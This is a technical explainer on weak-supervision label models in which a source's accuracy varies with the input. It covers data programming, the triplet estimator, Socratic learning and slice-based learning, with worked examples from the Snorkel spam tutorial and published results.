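# Label Models That Let a Source's Accuracy Vary with the Input

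## How data programming estimates accuracy, and what one number per source hides

A classifier such as a spam filter learns from examples labeled with the right answer, and for most tasks people have to supply those labels by hand. Programmatic weak supervision is a family of methods that avoids most of this work. People collect labels for a large set of unlabeled items from several quick but imperfect sources, such as keyword rules, database lookups, existing models and crowd workers, and a statistical model combines them into one label per item. The model weights each source by its accuracy, the probability that the source is right when it gives a label. It estimates these accuracies without any correct answers, from how often the sources agree with one another.

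The standard methods estimate one accuracy per source for the whole dataset, but a source's accuracy usually varies with the input. A database of known facts helps on the topics it covers and hardly at all elsewhere, and a rule that someone wrote after reading fifty documents fits documents like those. Label models with input-dependent accuracy replace the single number with a function of the input.

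### Ten rules for spam

Snorkel, an open-source system for weak supervision, has a tutorial on classifying YouTube comments as spam or "ham" (ordinary comments). The training set contains unlabeled comments on four videos, and the test set contains hand-labeled comments on a fifth.

The tutorial's sources are labeling functions, short programs that take a comment and return spam, ham or nothing. One returns spam if the text contains "check" and later "out". Another returns ham if the comment has fewer than five words, since genuine comments are often short, such as "cool video!". A third runs an off-the-shelf sentiment tool and returns ham when the comment scores as subjective. A function abstains when it returns nothing, and its coverage is the share of inputs on which it votes. The "check out" rule covers 23.4% of the training comments, the subjectivity rule 35.8%, and a rule for very positive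 sentiment only 3.5%. The ten rules often disagree. The comment "Check my channel, please!" gets spam votes from the rules for "my" and "please" and a ham vote from the rule for short comments.

The label model turns each pattern of votes into a probability of spam. On the test comments, a plain majority vote is right 84.0% of the time, and the label model, which weights the rules, is right 86.0% of the time. The last step trains an end model, an ordinary classifier that takes the comment's text as input, on the label model's output. The end model is right 94.4% of the time, partly because it can also label comments on which every rule abstains.

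One of the tutorial's discarded rules shows the problem with giving a source a single accuracy. The rule marks as spam any comment that contains "check", with or without "out", and covers 25.8% of the data. A sample of the comments it marked looked correctly labeled. A sample of those with no "out" after "check" was also mostly spam, but it included a good number of mistakes, such as "I'm only checking the views". The rule is very accurate on comments where "out" follows "check" and mediocre on the others, so its overall accuracy depends mostly on how common each kind is.

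### From patient records to data programming

Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, estimated the error rates of several observers who record the same facts about a patient when nobody knows the true answer. Their procedure starts with a guess at each observer's error rates and uses it to compute how probable each answer is for each patient. It then recomputes the error rates from those probabilities, and repeats both steps until the estimates settle. They called the procedure "slow but sure". Crowdsourcing researchers later adopted the model, with paid annotators as the observers.

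*Data Programming* (Ratner, De Sa and colleagues, 2016) replaced the observers with programs called labeling functions. In its basic model, each labeling function has a coverage β and an accuracy α. It abstains with probability 1 − β, votes correctly with probability βα and votes wrongly with probability β(1 − α). The probability of any pattern of votes is the product of these terms over all functions, averaged over the two possible true labels. The model is fitted by searching for the values of α and β that make the observed patterns most probable.

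With independent sources this is equivalent to the basic crowdsourcing model, as Ratner and colleagues acknowledge. But crowdsourcing has many workers who each label a little, while data programming has a small set of functions that each cover a large part of the data. They proved that in this setting, under certain assumptions, the end model's error falls with the number of unlabeled examples, which are nearly free, at the same rate as it would with the number of hand-labeled ones. On tasks such as finding statements in the scientific literature that a gene causes a disease, the method's F1, a score out of 100 that combines precision and recall, was on average 2.34 points higher than that of a baseline that took its labels from a knowledge base.

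*Snorkel* (Ratner, Bach and colleagues, 2017) turned the method into a complete system. In its user study, subject-matter experts built models 2.8 times faster than by hand labeling, and predictive performance was on average 45.5% higher than with seven hours of hand labeling. The approach is still used, now with sources that rely on AI models. *SALUS* (2026) applies it to look for wrong entries in benchmarks for translating plain-language questions into database queries. Its labeling functions vote on evidence such as whether query results are consistent and whether a query matches the question's intent, and a label model combines the votes into a probability that the entry is correct.

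### The triplet method

Researchers have since found several ways to compute the accuracies, and *A Survey on Programmatic Weak Supervision* (Zhang, Hsieh and colleagues, 2022) reviews them. The simplest to follow on paper comes from *Fast and Three-rious* (Fu, Chen and colleagues, 2020) and needs no iterative fitting.

The true label y is +1 or −1. The vote of source i, λᵢ, is also +1 or −1, or 0 if the source abstains. If source i is right with probability pᵢ when it votes, then aᵢ = 2pᵢ − 1 measures its accuracy on a scale where 1 is always right, 0 is chance and −1 is always wrong. The product λᵢy is +1 when the source is right and −1 when it is wrong, so its expected value when the source votes is aᵢ.

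Without y nobody can average λᵢy. But the product of two votes is visible, and since y² = 1,

λ₁λ₂ = (λ₁y)(λ₂y).

Now comes the assumption that carries the method, conditional independence: once the true label is known, one source's vote gives no further information about another's. If each source also errs equally often on both classes, then whether source 1 is right is independent of whether source 2 is right, and the expectation of the product splits in two:

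E[λ₁λ₂] = E[λ₁y] · E[λ₂y] = a₁a₂.

This is one equation with two unknowns. A third source brings the total to three equations, for a₁a₂, a₁a₃ and a₂a₃, with three unknowns. Multiplying the first two and dividing by the third leaves a₁², so

|a₁| = √( E[λ₁λ₂] · E[λ₁λ₃] / E[λ₂λ₃] ),

and likewise for the other two. Suppose sources 1 and 2 agree on 74% of inputs, 1 and 3 on 66%, and 2 and 3 on 62%. The expected products are the agreement rate minus the disagreement rate: 0.48, 0.32 and 0.24. The formula gives a₁ = √(0.48 · 0.32 / 0.24) = 0.8, and in the same way a₂ = 0.6 and a₃ = 0.4. The three sources are right 90%, 80% and 70% of the time, and no one has looked at a single correct answer.

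The square root loses the sign, so the method cannot distinguish three sources that are right 90% of the time from three that are wrong 90% of the time, since both sets agree among themselves equally often. Fu and colleagues resolve this ambiguity by assuming that the sources are better than random on average. When sources abstain, the averages include only inputs on which both sources vote. With more than three sources, there are many possible triplets, each giving a slightly different estimate, and Fu and colleagues take the mean or median of all the estimates. When they used randomly chosen triplets instead, performance fell by 23.8 points on average.

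The estimate is fragile when sources are weak, because the formula then divides by an agreement close to zero. The error bound that Fu and colleagues prove shrinks with the square root of the number of inputs but grows with the fifth power of 1/a for the weakest source. Their method recovered the parameters 170 times faster on average than earlier label models, and its end models were generally as good or better.

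### From accuracies to a label

Given the accuracies, Bayes' rule produces the label. Each vote for spam multiplies the odds of spam by p/(1 − p), where p is that source's accuracy, and each vote for ham divides the odds by the same quantity:

odds of spam = prior odds × (product of p/(1 − p) over spam votes) ÷ (product of p/(1 − p) over ham votes).

Abstentions don't affect the odds, because the model assumes that a source abstains equally often on spam and on ham. Suppose spam and ham are equally common, and the 90% source from the last example votes spam while the 80% and 70% sources vote ham. The odds of spam are then 9 ÷ (4 × 7/3) ≈ 0.96, a 49% chance. A majority vote would choose ham, but the label model gives nearly even odds, which is correct if the accuracies are right.

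The input itself appears nowhere in this calculation. Chen, Fu and colleagues (2022), in *Shoring Up the Foundations*, write the assumption down and call it the most common one in weak supervision:

Pr(y | λ, x) = Pr(y | λ).

In this model, the probability of a label depends on the input x only through the votes. Two comments with the same pattern of votes get the same probability of spam, whatever else they contain. The 2016 guarantee for data programming requires a version of the same condition, that the true label is independent of the end model's features given the votes.

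Taken literally, the condition is false in every application, so what matters is how far it is from true. When all ten spam rules abstain, for example, the votes carry almost no information, but the text still carries enough for the end model to classify the comments. Varma, He and colleagues (2016) argued early on in *Socratic Learning* that uniform accuracy rarely holds in real tasks, because a knowledge base is usually relevant to only part of the data and people write heuristics from an incomplete picture of it. Chen and colleagues think that a model with one quality per source is probably misspecified in most practical cases.

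### Two halves of a dataset

In a small example, spam and ham are equally common, and three sources vote on every comment. On one half of the data, each source is right 90% of the time (a = 0.8). On the other half, each is right 60% of the time (a = 0.2). The sources err independently within each half. Overall, each source is right 75% of the time (a = 0.5).

The label model has no information about which half an input belongs to, so it pools the two. The expected product of two votes is 0.8² = 0.64 in the first half and 0.2² = 0.04 in the second, which averages to 0.34. This average is the same for all three pairs of sources, so the triplet formula returns √0.34 ≈ 0.58 for each source. That corresponds to an accuracy of 79%, four points above the true average of 75%.

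The larger error comes with the labels. By Bayes' rule, three agreeing votes from 79% sources give odds of about 55 to 1:

| Votes | Label model's probability for the majority side | True probability, first half | True probability, second half |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three agree | 98% | 99.9% | 77% |
| Two against one | 79% | 90% | 60% |

The more probable label is the same in every cell, since with three equal sources it is always the majority label. The harm comes from wrong probabilities, because people who build training sets often keep only the labels above some threshold. *Reliable Programmatic Weak Supervision with Confidence Intervals for Label Probabilities* (Álvarez, Mazuelas and colleagues, 2025) points out that if only 60% of the labels with predicted probability above 0.9 are correct, a classifier trained on them will be highly inaccurate. In the two-halves dataset, a threshold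 of 0.9 keeps exactly the comments on which all three sources agree. About 6.4% of their labels are wrong, compared with the 1.8% the label model implies, and more than 98% of the wrong ones are in the second half. Someone checking a random sample might find an overall error rate of 6.4% tolerable, even though nearly a quarter of the kept labels from the second half are wrong.

Why does the estimate come out too high? If aᵢ(x) is the accuracy of source i on input x, and the sources err independently at each x, then the pooled agreement is

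E[λ₁λ₂] = (average of a₁) · (average of a₂) + Cov(a₁(x), a₂(x)).

The triplet method assumes that the covariance is zero. Here the averages contribute 0.25 and the covariance 0.09, because both sources are more accurate on the same half of the comments. The sources are conditionally independent within each half, but this shared pattern makes them dependent when the halves are combined. If source 1 is right on a comment, the chance that the comment belongs to the first half rises from 50% to 60%, and the chance that source 2 is right rises to 78%. If source 1 is wrong, the chance that source 2 is right falls to 66%.

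The covariance can also be negative. Suppose source 1 is strong in the first half and weak in the second, source 2 is the reverse, and source 3 is right 80% of the time in both halves. The formula then estimates the accuracy of sources 1 and 2 at 70% instead of 75%, and that of source 3 at 87.5% instead of 80%. Source 3 gets the worst estimate even though its accuracy doesn't vary.

If only one source varies, the covariance is zero and the label model estimates that source's average accuracy exactly. For the 90%/60% source and two steady 80% sources, the products are 0.30, 0.30 and 0.36, and √(0.30 · 0.30 / 0.36) = 0.5, which corresponds to the true average accuracy of 75%. But even with the correct average, the label model can give wrong probabilities and labels. When only the varying source votes, the model gives its label a 75% probability everywhere, although the vote is right 90% of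 the time in the first half and 60% in the second. If the varying source votes spam, one steady source votes ham and the other abstains, the model computes odds of 4 to 3 for ham, but the true odds in the first half are 9 to 4 for spam.

### Dependence that regions do not explain

Sources can depend on each other for reasons other than varying accuracy. People often write overlapping rules. For example, every comment in the spam tutorial that contains "check out" also contains "check", so using both rules would count the same clue twice. In *Learning the Structure of Generative Models without Labeled Data*, Bach, He and colleagues (2017) warned that such dependencies are common and that ignoring them distorts the estimated accuracies. Their method uses the votes to find dependent pairs and adds them to the model, which raised F1 by 1.5 points on average in real applications. This helps with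 overlapping rules, but the model still gives each source a single accuracy.

Some of the dependence between real sources may come from inputs that are harder than others. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) measures the dependence among nine language models from seven developers. The models judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, on 1,000 items whose reference label was the majority choice of 100 human annotators. A standard formula from survey sampling converts the average correlation φ between the errors of k judges into a number of effective independent votes, k / (1 + (k − 1)φ). With φ = 0.391, the nine judges were equivalent to 2.18 independent votes. By the same formula, the three sources of the two-halves dataset are equivalent to 2.4. When all nine judges agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, whereas independent judges would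 have been wrong about 0.02% of the time. The Dawid-Skene method scored 70.7%, below the 72.0% of a majority vote.

Kohli then let accuracy vary by sorting the items into three groups according to how much the human annotators disagreed, and giving each judge separate error rates for each group. This explained only 6.8% of the 22-point gap between the panel's accuracy and what independent judges would achieve. Using ten groups explained 13.5%. Human disagreement is only one way to group the items, and groups based more closely on what causes the judges' errors might explain much more. Still, a plausible set of regions can leave most of the dependence between sources unexplained, especially if all the sources are wrong together in some regions.

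### What a better method has to supply

If the two halves were known, running the triplet method on each separately would give the correct values, √0.64 = 0.8 and √0.04 = 0.2, without any labels. The first thing to check about any method is therefore how it defines its regions. A person can name them, an algorithm can cluster similar inputs, or a neural network can let the accuracy vary smoothly without boundaries. Smaller regions contain fewer inputs, which makes the estimates less precise. With 1,000 comments in the weak half, the random error in a measured agreement is about 0.03, nearly as large as the 0.04 that the method has to detect.

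The second question is what signal the method learns from, because the votes alone may not be enough. In the two-halves dataset, the single-accuracy model correctly predicts that all three sources will agree on 50.5% of the comments. It also predicts the frequency of every other vote pattern exactly, so no amount of voting data from these three sources could reveal its mistake. With a fourth source of the same kind, the mistake would show up in how often an even number of the four vote spam, but the votes still wouldn't show which comments belong to which half. That information has to come from the inputs, from a second model trained on them, or from a person.

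The third question is whether the method needs gold labels, which are trusted to be correct but are usually few and expensive. A handful can show directly where a source fails and can settle the sign that agreement between sources leaves undetermined. But relying on them removes part of the appeal of data programming, and a method that uses them has to outperform a classifier trained directly on the gold labels.

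## Socratic learning: finding subsets from disagreement

Socratic learning, which Varma and colleagues introduced in 2016, defines its regions by features of the input, such as whether a text contains a certain phrase. It finds these features by comparing the label model's labels with the end model's predictions, so people don't have to name the regions in advance by writing slicing functions, which are short programs that mark a subset of the data.

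### The procedure

Varma and colleagues explain the idea with a toy task, deciding whether a photo shows a car or a plane. Three rules vote based on words in the photo's caption: "fly" and "cruise" count as votes for plane, and "drive" as a vote for car. The caption "drive with cruise control" gets one vote each way, and the label model gives plane a probability of 65%. The end model uses the image and classifies the photo as a car. If disagreements like this between the two models depend on whether the photo shows sky, then the presence or absence of sky helps predict when the "cruise" rule is accurate.

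The full procedure has six steps:

1. Fit a label model with one accuracy per source and label the training data with it.
2. Train the end model on these labels, then let it predict labels for the same data.
3. For each input, compute the disagreement −Y_G · Y_D. Here Y_G is the label model's expected label, between −1 and 1, and Y_D is the end model's label, −1 or 1.
4. Fit a regression, the difference model, that predicts the disagreement from a large set of yes-or-no features. Keep the most predictive ones.
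5. Refit the label model with an extra accuracy term for each chosen feature, and retrain the end model on the new labels.
6. Repeat steps 4 and 5 with one more feature each time, until performance stops improving.

If plane is +1, the expected label for the "cruise control" photo is 0.65 − 0.35 = 0.3. The end model's label is −1, so the disagreement is 0.3. When the two models agree, the value is negative, and it reaches −1 if the label model is certain. The value also depends on the label model's confidence, so it is higher where votes are few or split. A feature can therefore predict "disagreement" just by marking inputs with few or split votes.

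The difference model is a LASSO regression, which chooses coefficients θ that minimize

Σ (disagreement − θ · x)² + ρ Σ |θ|,

where x holds the input's features. The second term penalizes large coefficients and sets most of them to exactly zero, and a larger ρ leaves fewer features. In one of the experiments the difference model had 122,846 features to choose from, and the final label model used three. These features can differ from the end model's own inputs. When the end model was a neural network that processed raw text, Varma and colleagues still gave the difference model hand-designed features.

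### How a feature changes an accuracy

The original label model gives each source j one parameter φⱼ. A correct vote multiplies the probability of a vote pattern by e^φⱼ, and a wrong one multiplies it by e^−φⱼ, so the odds that a vote is right are e^(2φⱼ). The new model adds a weight wᵢⱼ for each source j and chosen feature xᵢ, which is +1 or −1:

odds that source j is right = exp( 2 (φⱼ + w₁ⱼx₁ + … + w_Kⱼx_K) ).

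A source in the two-halves dataset is right 90% of the time in the first half and 60% in the second. If x is +1 in the first half and −1 in the second, then φ = 0.65 and w = 0.45. The odds that the source is right are e^2.2 ≈ 9 in the first half and e^0.4 ≈ 1.5 in the second, which match its accuracies.

Given the feature, the label model can estimate these weights without gold labels, from the sources' agreement within each half. Three features divide the data into eight subsets, but each source needs only four parameters because the features' effects add up in log-odds. The model therefore can't represent a source whose accuracy changes only when two features occur together.

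### What disagreement can reveal

The label model uses only the votes, while the end model uses the whole input. In the two-halves dataset, the majority label is wrong on 2.8% of the comments in the first half and 35.2% in the second. A perfect end model would disagree with the majority label at those rates, so a feature that marks the second half would clearly correlate with disagreement.

The end model doesn't have to be perfect. Suppose it is right 80% of the time in both halves, and its errors are unrelated to the label model's. The disagreement rates become 22% and 41%, so the difference between the halves shrinks from 32 points to 19, which is still easy to detect. An early version of the paper by Varma and colleagues explicitly assumes that whether the end model is right is independent both of the feature and of whether the sources are right.

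This is a demanding requirement, because the end model's training labels came from those same sources. If the end model reproduces every mistake, there is no disagreement anywhere and the method has no way to find the weak half. Choosing a feature that marks where the end model is bad is a less harmful error. The refitted label model would find similar agreement among the sources on both sides of the feature and give it a weight near zero, so the main effect would be some loss of precision.

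How often an end model corrects its labels depends on the model and the data. Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan (2024), in *Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, study when a strong model outperforms the weaker source that labeled its training data. Their example is a rule that labels a film review positive if "incredible" occurs more often than "horrible", and negative if it occurs less often. A classifier that uses only word counts can put all its weight on those two words and match the rule perfectly, which would leave a difference model no disagreements to learn from.

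Lang and colleagues then trained a classifier on embeddings, vectors from a pretrained language model. Where the rule voted, it was wrong on 11% of the negative reviews and 33% of the positive ones. In the worst of five training runs, the classifier was wrong on 4% and 35%, respectively. It disagreed with the rule on up to 12% of the negative reviews and 29% of the positive ones. These figures imply that the classifier was right in about four out of five disagreements on negative reviews, but only about half of those on positive reviews. Even so, disagreement was more common on the positive reviews, where the rule was less accurate, and the difference model needs only that pattern.

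Other evidence is less encouraging. In *Is BERT Robust to Label Noise?*, Zhu, Hedderich and colleagues (2022) trained the language model BERT on text with some wrong labels. Randomly replacing 70% of the labels in an English news dataset lowered accuracy by only about 10%. In a Hausa news dataset labeled using word lists, about half the labels were wrong, and performance was up to 35% lower than with clean labels. BERT fitted the right and wrong Hausa labels at similar rates, probably because word lists produce the same wrong label whenever the same words appear, which makes the wrong labels as easy to learn as the right ones.

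One remedy is to keep a rule's errors out of the training data for the model that checks it. *ULF* (Sedova and Roth, 2022) groups inputs by which combination of rules applies to them. It trains a classifier on some groups, predicts labels for the others, and uses the confident predictions to revise how strongly each rule points to each class. On the YouTube comments, for example, this weakens the link between the word "my" and spam. ULF averaged 68.4 points over six datasets, compared with 66.8 for the best alternative. It makes disagreement more informative, but it doesn't find subsets, because it corrects each rule the same way on every input.

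### The recovery theorem

Varma and colleagues prove that, with enough data, LASSO very probably selects all the relevant features and no others. "Relevant" here means useful for predicting the disagreement. The theorem makes four assumptions:

- Irrelevant features overlap with the relevant ones by at most 1 − u.
- Relevant features don't overlap too much with one another, with a constant b as the limit.
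- Each relevant feature has a weight of at least g in the best linear prediction of the disagreement.
- No irrelevant feature has a correlation above ug/b − m with the part of the disagreement that the relevant features leave unexplained, for some margin m > 0.

With P features in total, the selection fails with probability at most δ if the number of inputs N satisfies

N ≥ ( max(8b⁴/g², 32) / m² ) · log(4P/δ).

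The required N depends on the number of features only through a logarithm. With δ at 5% and the other constants fixed, going from 100 features to 122,846 raises N by about 80%. In simulations with 100 features, three of them relevant, the chance of finding all three rose quickly to 1 as the amount of data grew.

For text, though, the constants matter more than the logarithm. If two unrelated words each appear in 1% of documents, their +1/−1 codes match 98% of the time because both words are usually absent. By the theorem's measure they overlap by 0.96, so u is at most 0.04, and m can't be larger than u. The bound then requires more than 300,000 documents, but the dataset with 122,846 features has only 8,268. The method may well work with far fewer, but the theorem doesn't explain its success on such data. It also doesn't establish whether the disagreement reflects the sources' accuracy.

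### Four tasks

Varma and colleagues tested the method on four tasks. In CDR, the goal is to identify which chemicals cause which diseases according to medical abstracts, using 33 sources. In disease tagging, it is to find mentions of diseases in such abstracts, using 16 sources. Experts had spent several weeks tuning rules and knowledge bases for both tasks. The Twitter task is to classify the sentiment of tweets about airlines from the votes of 503 crowd workers. The last task is to determine whether an image from the MS-COCO collection shows a person, using three rules that check the captions.

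The table shows the end model's F1 on test data for the first two tasks and its accuracy for the others. The end models are logistic regression, an LSTM (a neural network for text), and AlexNet (a neural network for images).

| Task and end model | One accuracy per source | Socratic learning | Full supervision | Share of gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CDR, logistic regression | 48.86 | 52.19 | 54.80 | 56.06% |
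| CDR, LSTM | 53.80 | 54.70 | 58.40 | 19.57% |
| Disease tagging, logistic regression | 78.63 | 79.72 | 86.47 | 13.90% |
| Disease tagging, LSTM | 70.96 | 71.95 | 81.65 | 9.26% |
| Twitter, logistic regression | 65.04 | 67.48 | – | – |
| MS-COCO, AlexNet | 59.47 | 61.70 | 65.08 | 39.75% |

The gains over the single-accuracy model range from 0.90 to 3.33 points. Performance began to fall after three features were added on the first two tasks and after two on the others.

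The paper's abstract reports an error reduction of up to 56.06%. This figure is the share of the gap to full supervision that the method closed on CDR, where the score rose by 3.33 points and the gap was 5.94 points. The shortfall from a perfect score of 100 fell by only 6.5%, from 51.14 to 47.81.

The label model's own scores rose by only 0.26 to 0.71 points. Varma and colleagues note that this comparison rounds each probability to a yes or no and so misses changes in confidence. That is plausible, because in the two-halves dataset, too, only the probabilities were wrong. The LSTM's disease-tagging result is less clearly a sign of better accuracy estimates. Recall rose from 94.5% to 98.1% while precision stayed at 56.8%, which could just mean that the network accepted almost every candidate as a disease.

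The benefit also depends on how much work went into the sources. In the early version of the paper, disease tagging with 32 heavily engineered rules scored 85.28 with one accuracy per source and 85.29 with three added features. With 16 simpler rules, the score rose from 79.07 to 80.02.

### "Induction of anesthesia"

People can read the chosen features and edit their rules accordingly. One disease-tagging rule marked a candidate as not a disease if "anesthesia" appeared nearby. The difference model selected the phrase "induction of", and the refitted label model gave the rule a lower accuracy where that phrase occurred. Biomedical experts confirmed this pattern. The phrase is common in surgical reports, which often name possible diseases close to the word "anesthesia".

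In *Flipper* (Varma, Iter and colleagues, 2017), the experts then searched for related phrases and noticed that the words directly after "induction of" are usually not diseases, as in "induction of anesthesia" or "induction of labor". They added a narrower rule that marks only the word after the phrase as a non-disease, which raised F1 by 1.15 points over automatic Socratic learning.

Across the four tasks, such edits added between 0.10 and 2.24 points. The largest gain was on the images, where the selected features pointed to captions containing the word "people". The rules matched words like "man" and "person" but missed groups. A better accuracy estimate can't fix this, because no source votes on those captions.

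A small user study in the *Flipper* paper shows the same effect. Three graduate students wrote five rules that used plot summaries to separate action films from romances. The rules covered 17.6% of the training data, and the end model classified 68.8% of 500 test films correctly. Socratic learning selected the phrases "get back" and "receive" and raised accuracy to 69.6%, a difference of four films. The students could not interpret these phrases until a text-analysis tool listed related words, such as "thieves" for the first and "enamored" for the second. Two new rules based on those words increased coverage to 24.5% and accuracy to 72%. *Refining Labeling Functions with Limited Labeled Data* (2025) automated this kind of repair by representing rules as decision trees and correcting them with a few gold labels.

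### Knowing when to stop

Socratic learning estimates accuracies without gold labels, but Varma and colleagues used a labeled development set to decide how many features to add. When no such set is available, they suggest tracking how often the label model and the end model agree. Agreement rose with the first few features and fell when too many made the label model overfit. These changes were small, since agreement in their plots stayed between roughly 97% and 100% of the development examples. Like Socratic learning itself, this check is weak when the end model reproduces all the label model's errors, because the two models then agree completely from the start.

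The comparison should also account for the labeled development set. *Weaker Than You Think* (2023) tested several methods for learning from weak labels and found that without clean validation data, none did clearly better than the weak labels themselves. On most datasets, training directly on the clean data beat these methods when there were more than ten clean examples per class. The film study had 284 labeled development examples for two classes, a quarter as many as its 1,136 training examples, and did not report how well a classifier trained on those 284 alone would have done.

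## Subsets named by people: slicing functions and source bias mitigation

Socratic learning searches for the subsets on which sources fail, but sometimes people already know them. An engineer who has read through a model's errors may know that the model does badly on night-time images, and a bank knows which of its applicants are immigrants. Slice-based learning and source bias mitigation start from subsets that people have named. Slice-based learning gives the end model extra parameters for each subset, while source bias mitigation replaces a source's votes on the group where the source is less accurate.

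### Slicing functions

*Slice-based Learning* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2019) defines a slice as a subset of the data that matters to an application. A developer marks a slice with a slicing function, which takes an input and returns 1 if the input seems to belong to the slice and 0 if not. In the paper's running example, a self-driving car misses cyclists at night. The developer writes one function that separates night from day by pixel intensity and another that runs a pretrained bicycle detector. For text, a slicing function can be one line of code that checks whether a sentence contains "where" or has fewer than five words.

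A slicing function marks a subset of inputs where a source's accuracy might differ. The Snorkel library implements slicing functions as a special kind of labeling function, but a slicing function that marks night-time images doesn't indicate whether an image shows a cyclist. It also doesn't estimate how accurate any source is at night, so another part of the system has to measure that.

Slicing functions can overlap and make mistakes. Some are too slow to run in a deployed product, or need private data that the product can't use. The model therefore learns to predict which slices an input belongs to, and the functions run only during training.

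### Experts and attention weights

The model for a yes-or-no task works as follows:

1. A backbone, which can be any neural network, turns the input into a vector z.
2. For each slice i, an indicator head computes a membership score qᵢ from z. It learns from the slicing function's output.
3. For each slice, a linear map turns z into an expert vector rᵢ, and a prediction head that all slices share turns rᵢ into a score pᵢ for the task itself. A positive score means yes and a negative one no. This path trains only on examples in the slice, so rᵢ specializes in them.
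4. Attention weights combine the expert vectors into one vector.
5. A final head makes the prediction from the combined vector.

The attention weights are

a = Softmax(Q + |P|),

where Q lists the membership scores and |P| lists the sizes of the experts' scores, which serve as their confidence. The softmax raises e to the power of each sum and divides by the total, so the weights add up to 1. The lists also include a base slice that contains every example.

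Suppose for some image the night expert has q = 2 and p = −3, the bicycle expert has q = −3 and p = 1, and the base slice has q = 3 and p = 1. The sums q + |p| are 5, −2 and 4. The night expert gets 73% of the weight, the base slice 27% and the bicycle expert less than 0.1%.

Since the formula adds the two terms, high confidence can make up for low membership. The night expert would get the same 73% on a daytime image with q = −2 if its score were 7 or −7. Chen and colleagues count this as an advantage, because a poor indicator can't cancel a good expert's influence. Adding the terms also lets an expert strongly influence the output for inputs unlike any it trained on.

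On synthetic data with four slices, the full formula had an overall F1 of 82.7, compared with 79.3 for confidence alone, 78.1 for membership alone and 77.1 for equal weights. The full formula did best on three slices, but on the fourth it scored 66.7, while equal weights scored 72.0.

### Results with true labels

In the main experiments, both the experts and the final head train on true labels. These experiments have no weak sources whose accuracy could vary, so they show only whether extra capacity helps a model on a named subset.

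In a synthetic test, a straight line correctly separates more than 95% of the points, but two small slices along the line break the pattern. An ordinary network scored 53 and 69 F1 on the two slices, while the slice-based model scored 91 and 81. A mixture of experts, which trains a full network for each slice, scored 88 on both but needed about twice as many parameters.

The real tasks are to judge whether a sentence is grammatical (CoLA), whether one sentence follows from another (RTE) and whether a video frame shows a cyclist (CyDet). CoLA uses the Matthews correlation, where 0 is chance and 100 is perfect, and the other two use F1. The overall scores are averages of five runs, with standard deviations.

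| Task | Ordinary model | Slice-based model | Average gain across slices | Largest gain on a slice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoLA | 57.8 ± 1.3 | 58.3 ± 0.7 | 2.5 | 19.0 |
| RTE | 67.0 ± 1.6 | 69.5 ± 0.8 | 4.6 | 10.9 |
| CyDet | 39.4 ± 5.4 | 40.9 ± 3.9 | 2.3 | 15.6 |

The paper's abstract reports gains of up to 4.6 F1 overall, but the results give 4.6 as the average gain across RTE's slices and 2.5 as the overall gain. On CoLA and CyDet, the overall gains are smaller than the spread between runs, which is why a NeurIPS 2019 reviewer called the gains modest. The largest gains on single slices are more impressive, but they were measured on little data, since the whole CoLA test set has only 1,000 sentences. On SuperGLUE, a set of difficult language tasks, slicing raised the aggregate score by 2.7 points over earlier submissions with the same architecture.

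A later test at Amazon also found that scores improved on the slices but barely changed overall. Wang, Lee and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Slice-Aware Representations with Mixture of Attentions*, applied slice-based learning to a simpler CoLA model. F1 rose from 0.60 to 0.71 on long sentences and from 0.65 to 0.72 on questions, while the overall score fell from 0.70 to 0.69. They also used the method to sort requests to a voice assistant into 64 intents. Accuracy rose by about two points on each of three slices and by 0.09 points overall. With more than two classes, each expert has one score per class and the attention formula no longer works as written, so they dropped the confidence term.

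The same NeurIPS reviewer had asked how the model's performance changes as slicing functions get noisier. The published paper includes a synthetic test with 40% and 80% noise. At 40%, the indicator head gave low membership scores to the wrongly marked points. At 80%, it gave all points roughly the same score, effectively ignoring the function. This is a sensible way to fail, but the test covers only the indicator's scores, so it doesn't show how much a noisy slicing function worsens the final predictions.

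### Labeling functions reused as slices

One experiment in *Slice-based Learning* does use weak labels. It covers CDR, the chemical-disease task from the Socratic learning experiments, and Spouses, which involves finding mentions of married couples in news articles. Chen and colleagues took the labeling functions from Snorkel's version of these tasks and combined their votes into probabilistic labels by data programming. They then reused the same functions as slicing functions, so that each marked a subset instead of voting for a class. They trained the slice-aware model on the probabilistic labels.

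F1 rose from 41.9 to 42.8 on Spouses and from 56.4 to 57.7 on CDR, with gains of up to 15.9 on individual slices. Chen and colleagues attribute the improvement to the model's access to the input features in each slice, whereas data programming weights the functions using only their votes. They describe this as using learned representations of the slices to model the accuracy of the training labels.

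The experiment doesn't fully support that description. The label model still assigned each function a single accuracy, and every expert trained on its labels. If a function is usually wrong on some subset and the label model follows it, the expert for that subset learns the mistake, with extra parameters to fit it. The gains more likely come from the end model making better use of its labels. Chen and colleagues don't report the spread between runs for these two gains or compare the model with an equally large one without slices. They also don't compare anything the model learned with the functions' true accuracies.

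### Slicing in software and in products

The open-source Snorkel library has a slice-aware classifier that takes a labeled dataset and a table of which examples are in which slices. It is an end model, separate from the label model, and supports only two classes. Its attention weights differ from the paper's because Snorkel multiplies membership by confidence instead of adding them.

A GitHub user, phihung, noticed that the code also differs from the paper by using the probability of the positive class as the expert's confidence. An expert that is certain the answer is no therefore has a confidence near zero, although |P| would be large. A maintainer replied that confidence means the size of the expert's score, as in the paper, but the code doesn't compute that. Results from the library may not match those in the paper as a result.

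The best-documented use in deployed products is at Apple. *Overton* (Ré, Niu and colleagues, 2019) describes a system for building and monitoring models, such as those that answer factual questions like "how tall is the president of the united states?" Engineers tag a subset, such as queries about nutrition, and mark it as a slice. Overton then reports accuracy on the slice and gives the model slightly more capacity for it. A tiny slice can still be important, such as the 0.1% of queries that involve a feature shown in an advertisement. With the same training data, one production system gained over 50 points of F1 on a slice of rare, complex disambiguations.

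Overton also uses ideas from Snorkel to estimate the accuracies of conflicting sources and combine them. It does this separately from slicing, and Ré and colleagues don't mention accuracies that differ between slices. Products built with Overton made 40% to 82% fewer errors than the systems they replaced, a range that *Declarative Machine Learning Systems* (2021) repeats. But the new systems differed from the old ones in many ways, and Ré and colleagues don't isolate the effect of slicing.

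Snorkel AI, the company that grew out of Snorkel, now offers slices mainly for inspecting data and models. According to *Using data slices*, part of the version 25.1 documentation for its commercial platform, slices "cannot be directly used for model training", although data scientists can filter their data by slice. In *Refine benchmark*, the company suggests adding slices and ground-truth labels when AI evaluators and human experts disagree too often. Here people use the slices and labels to measure a source's accuracy directly.

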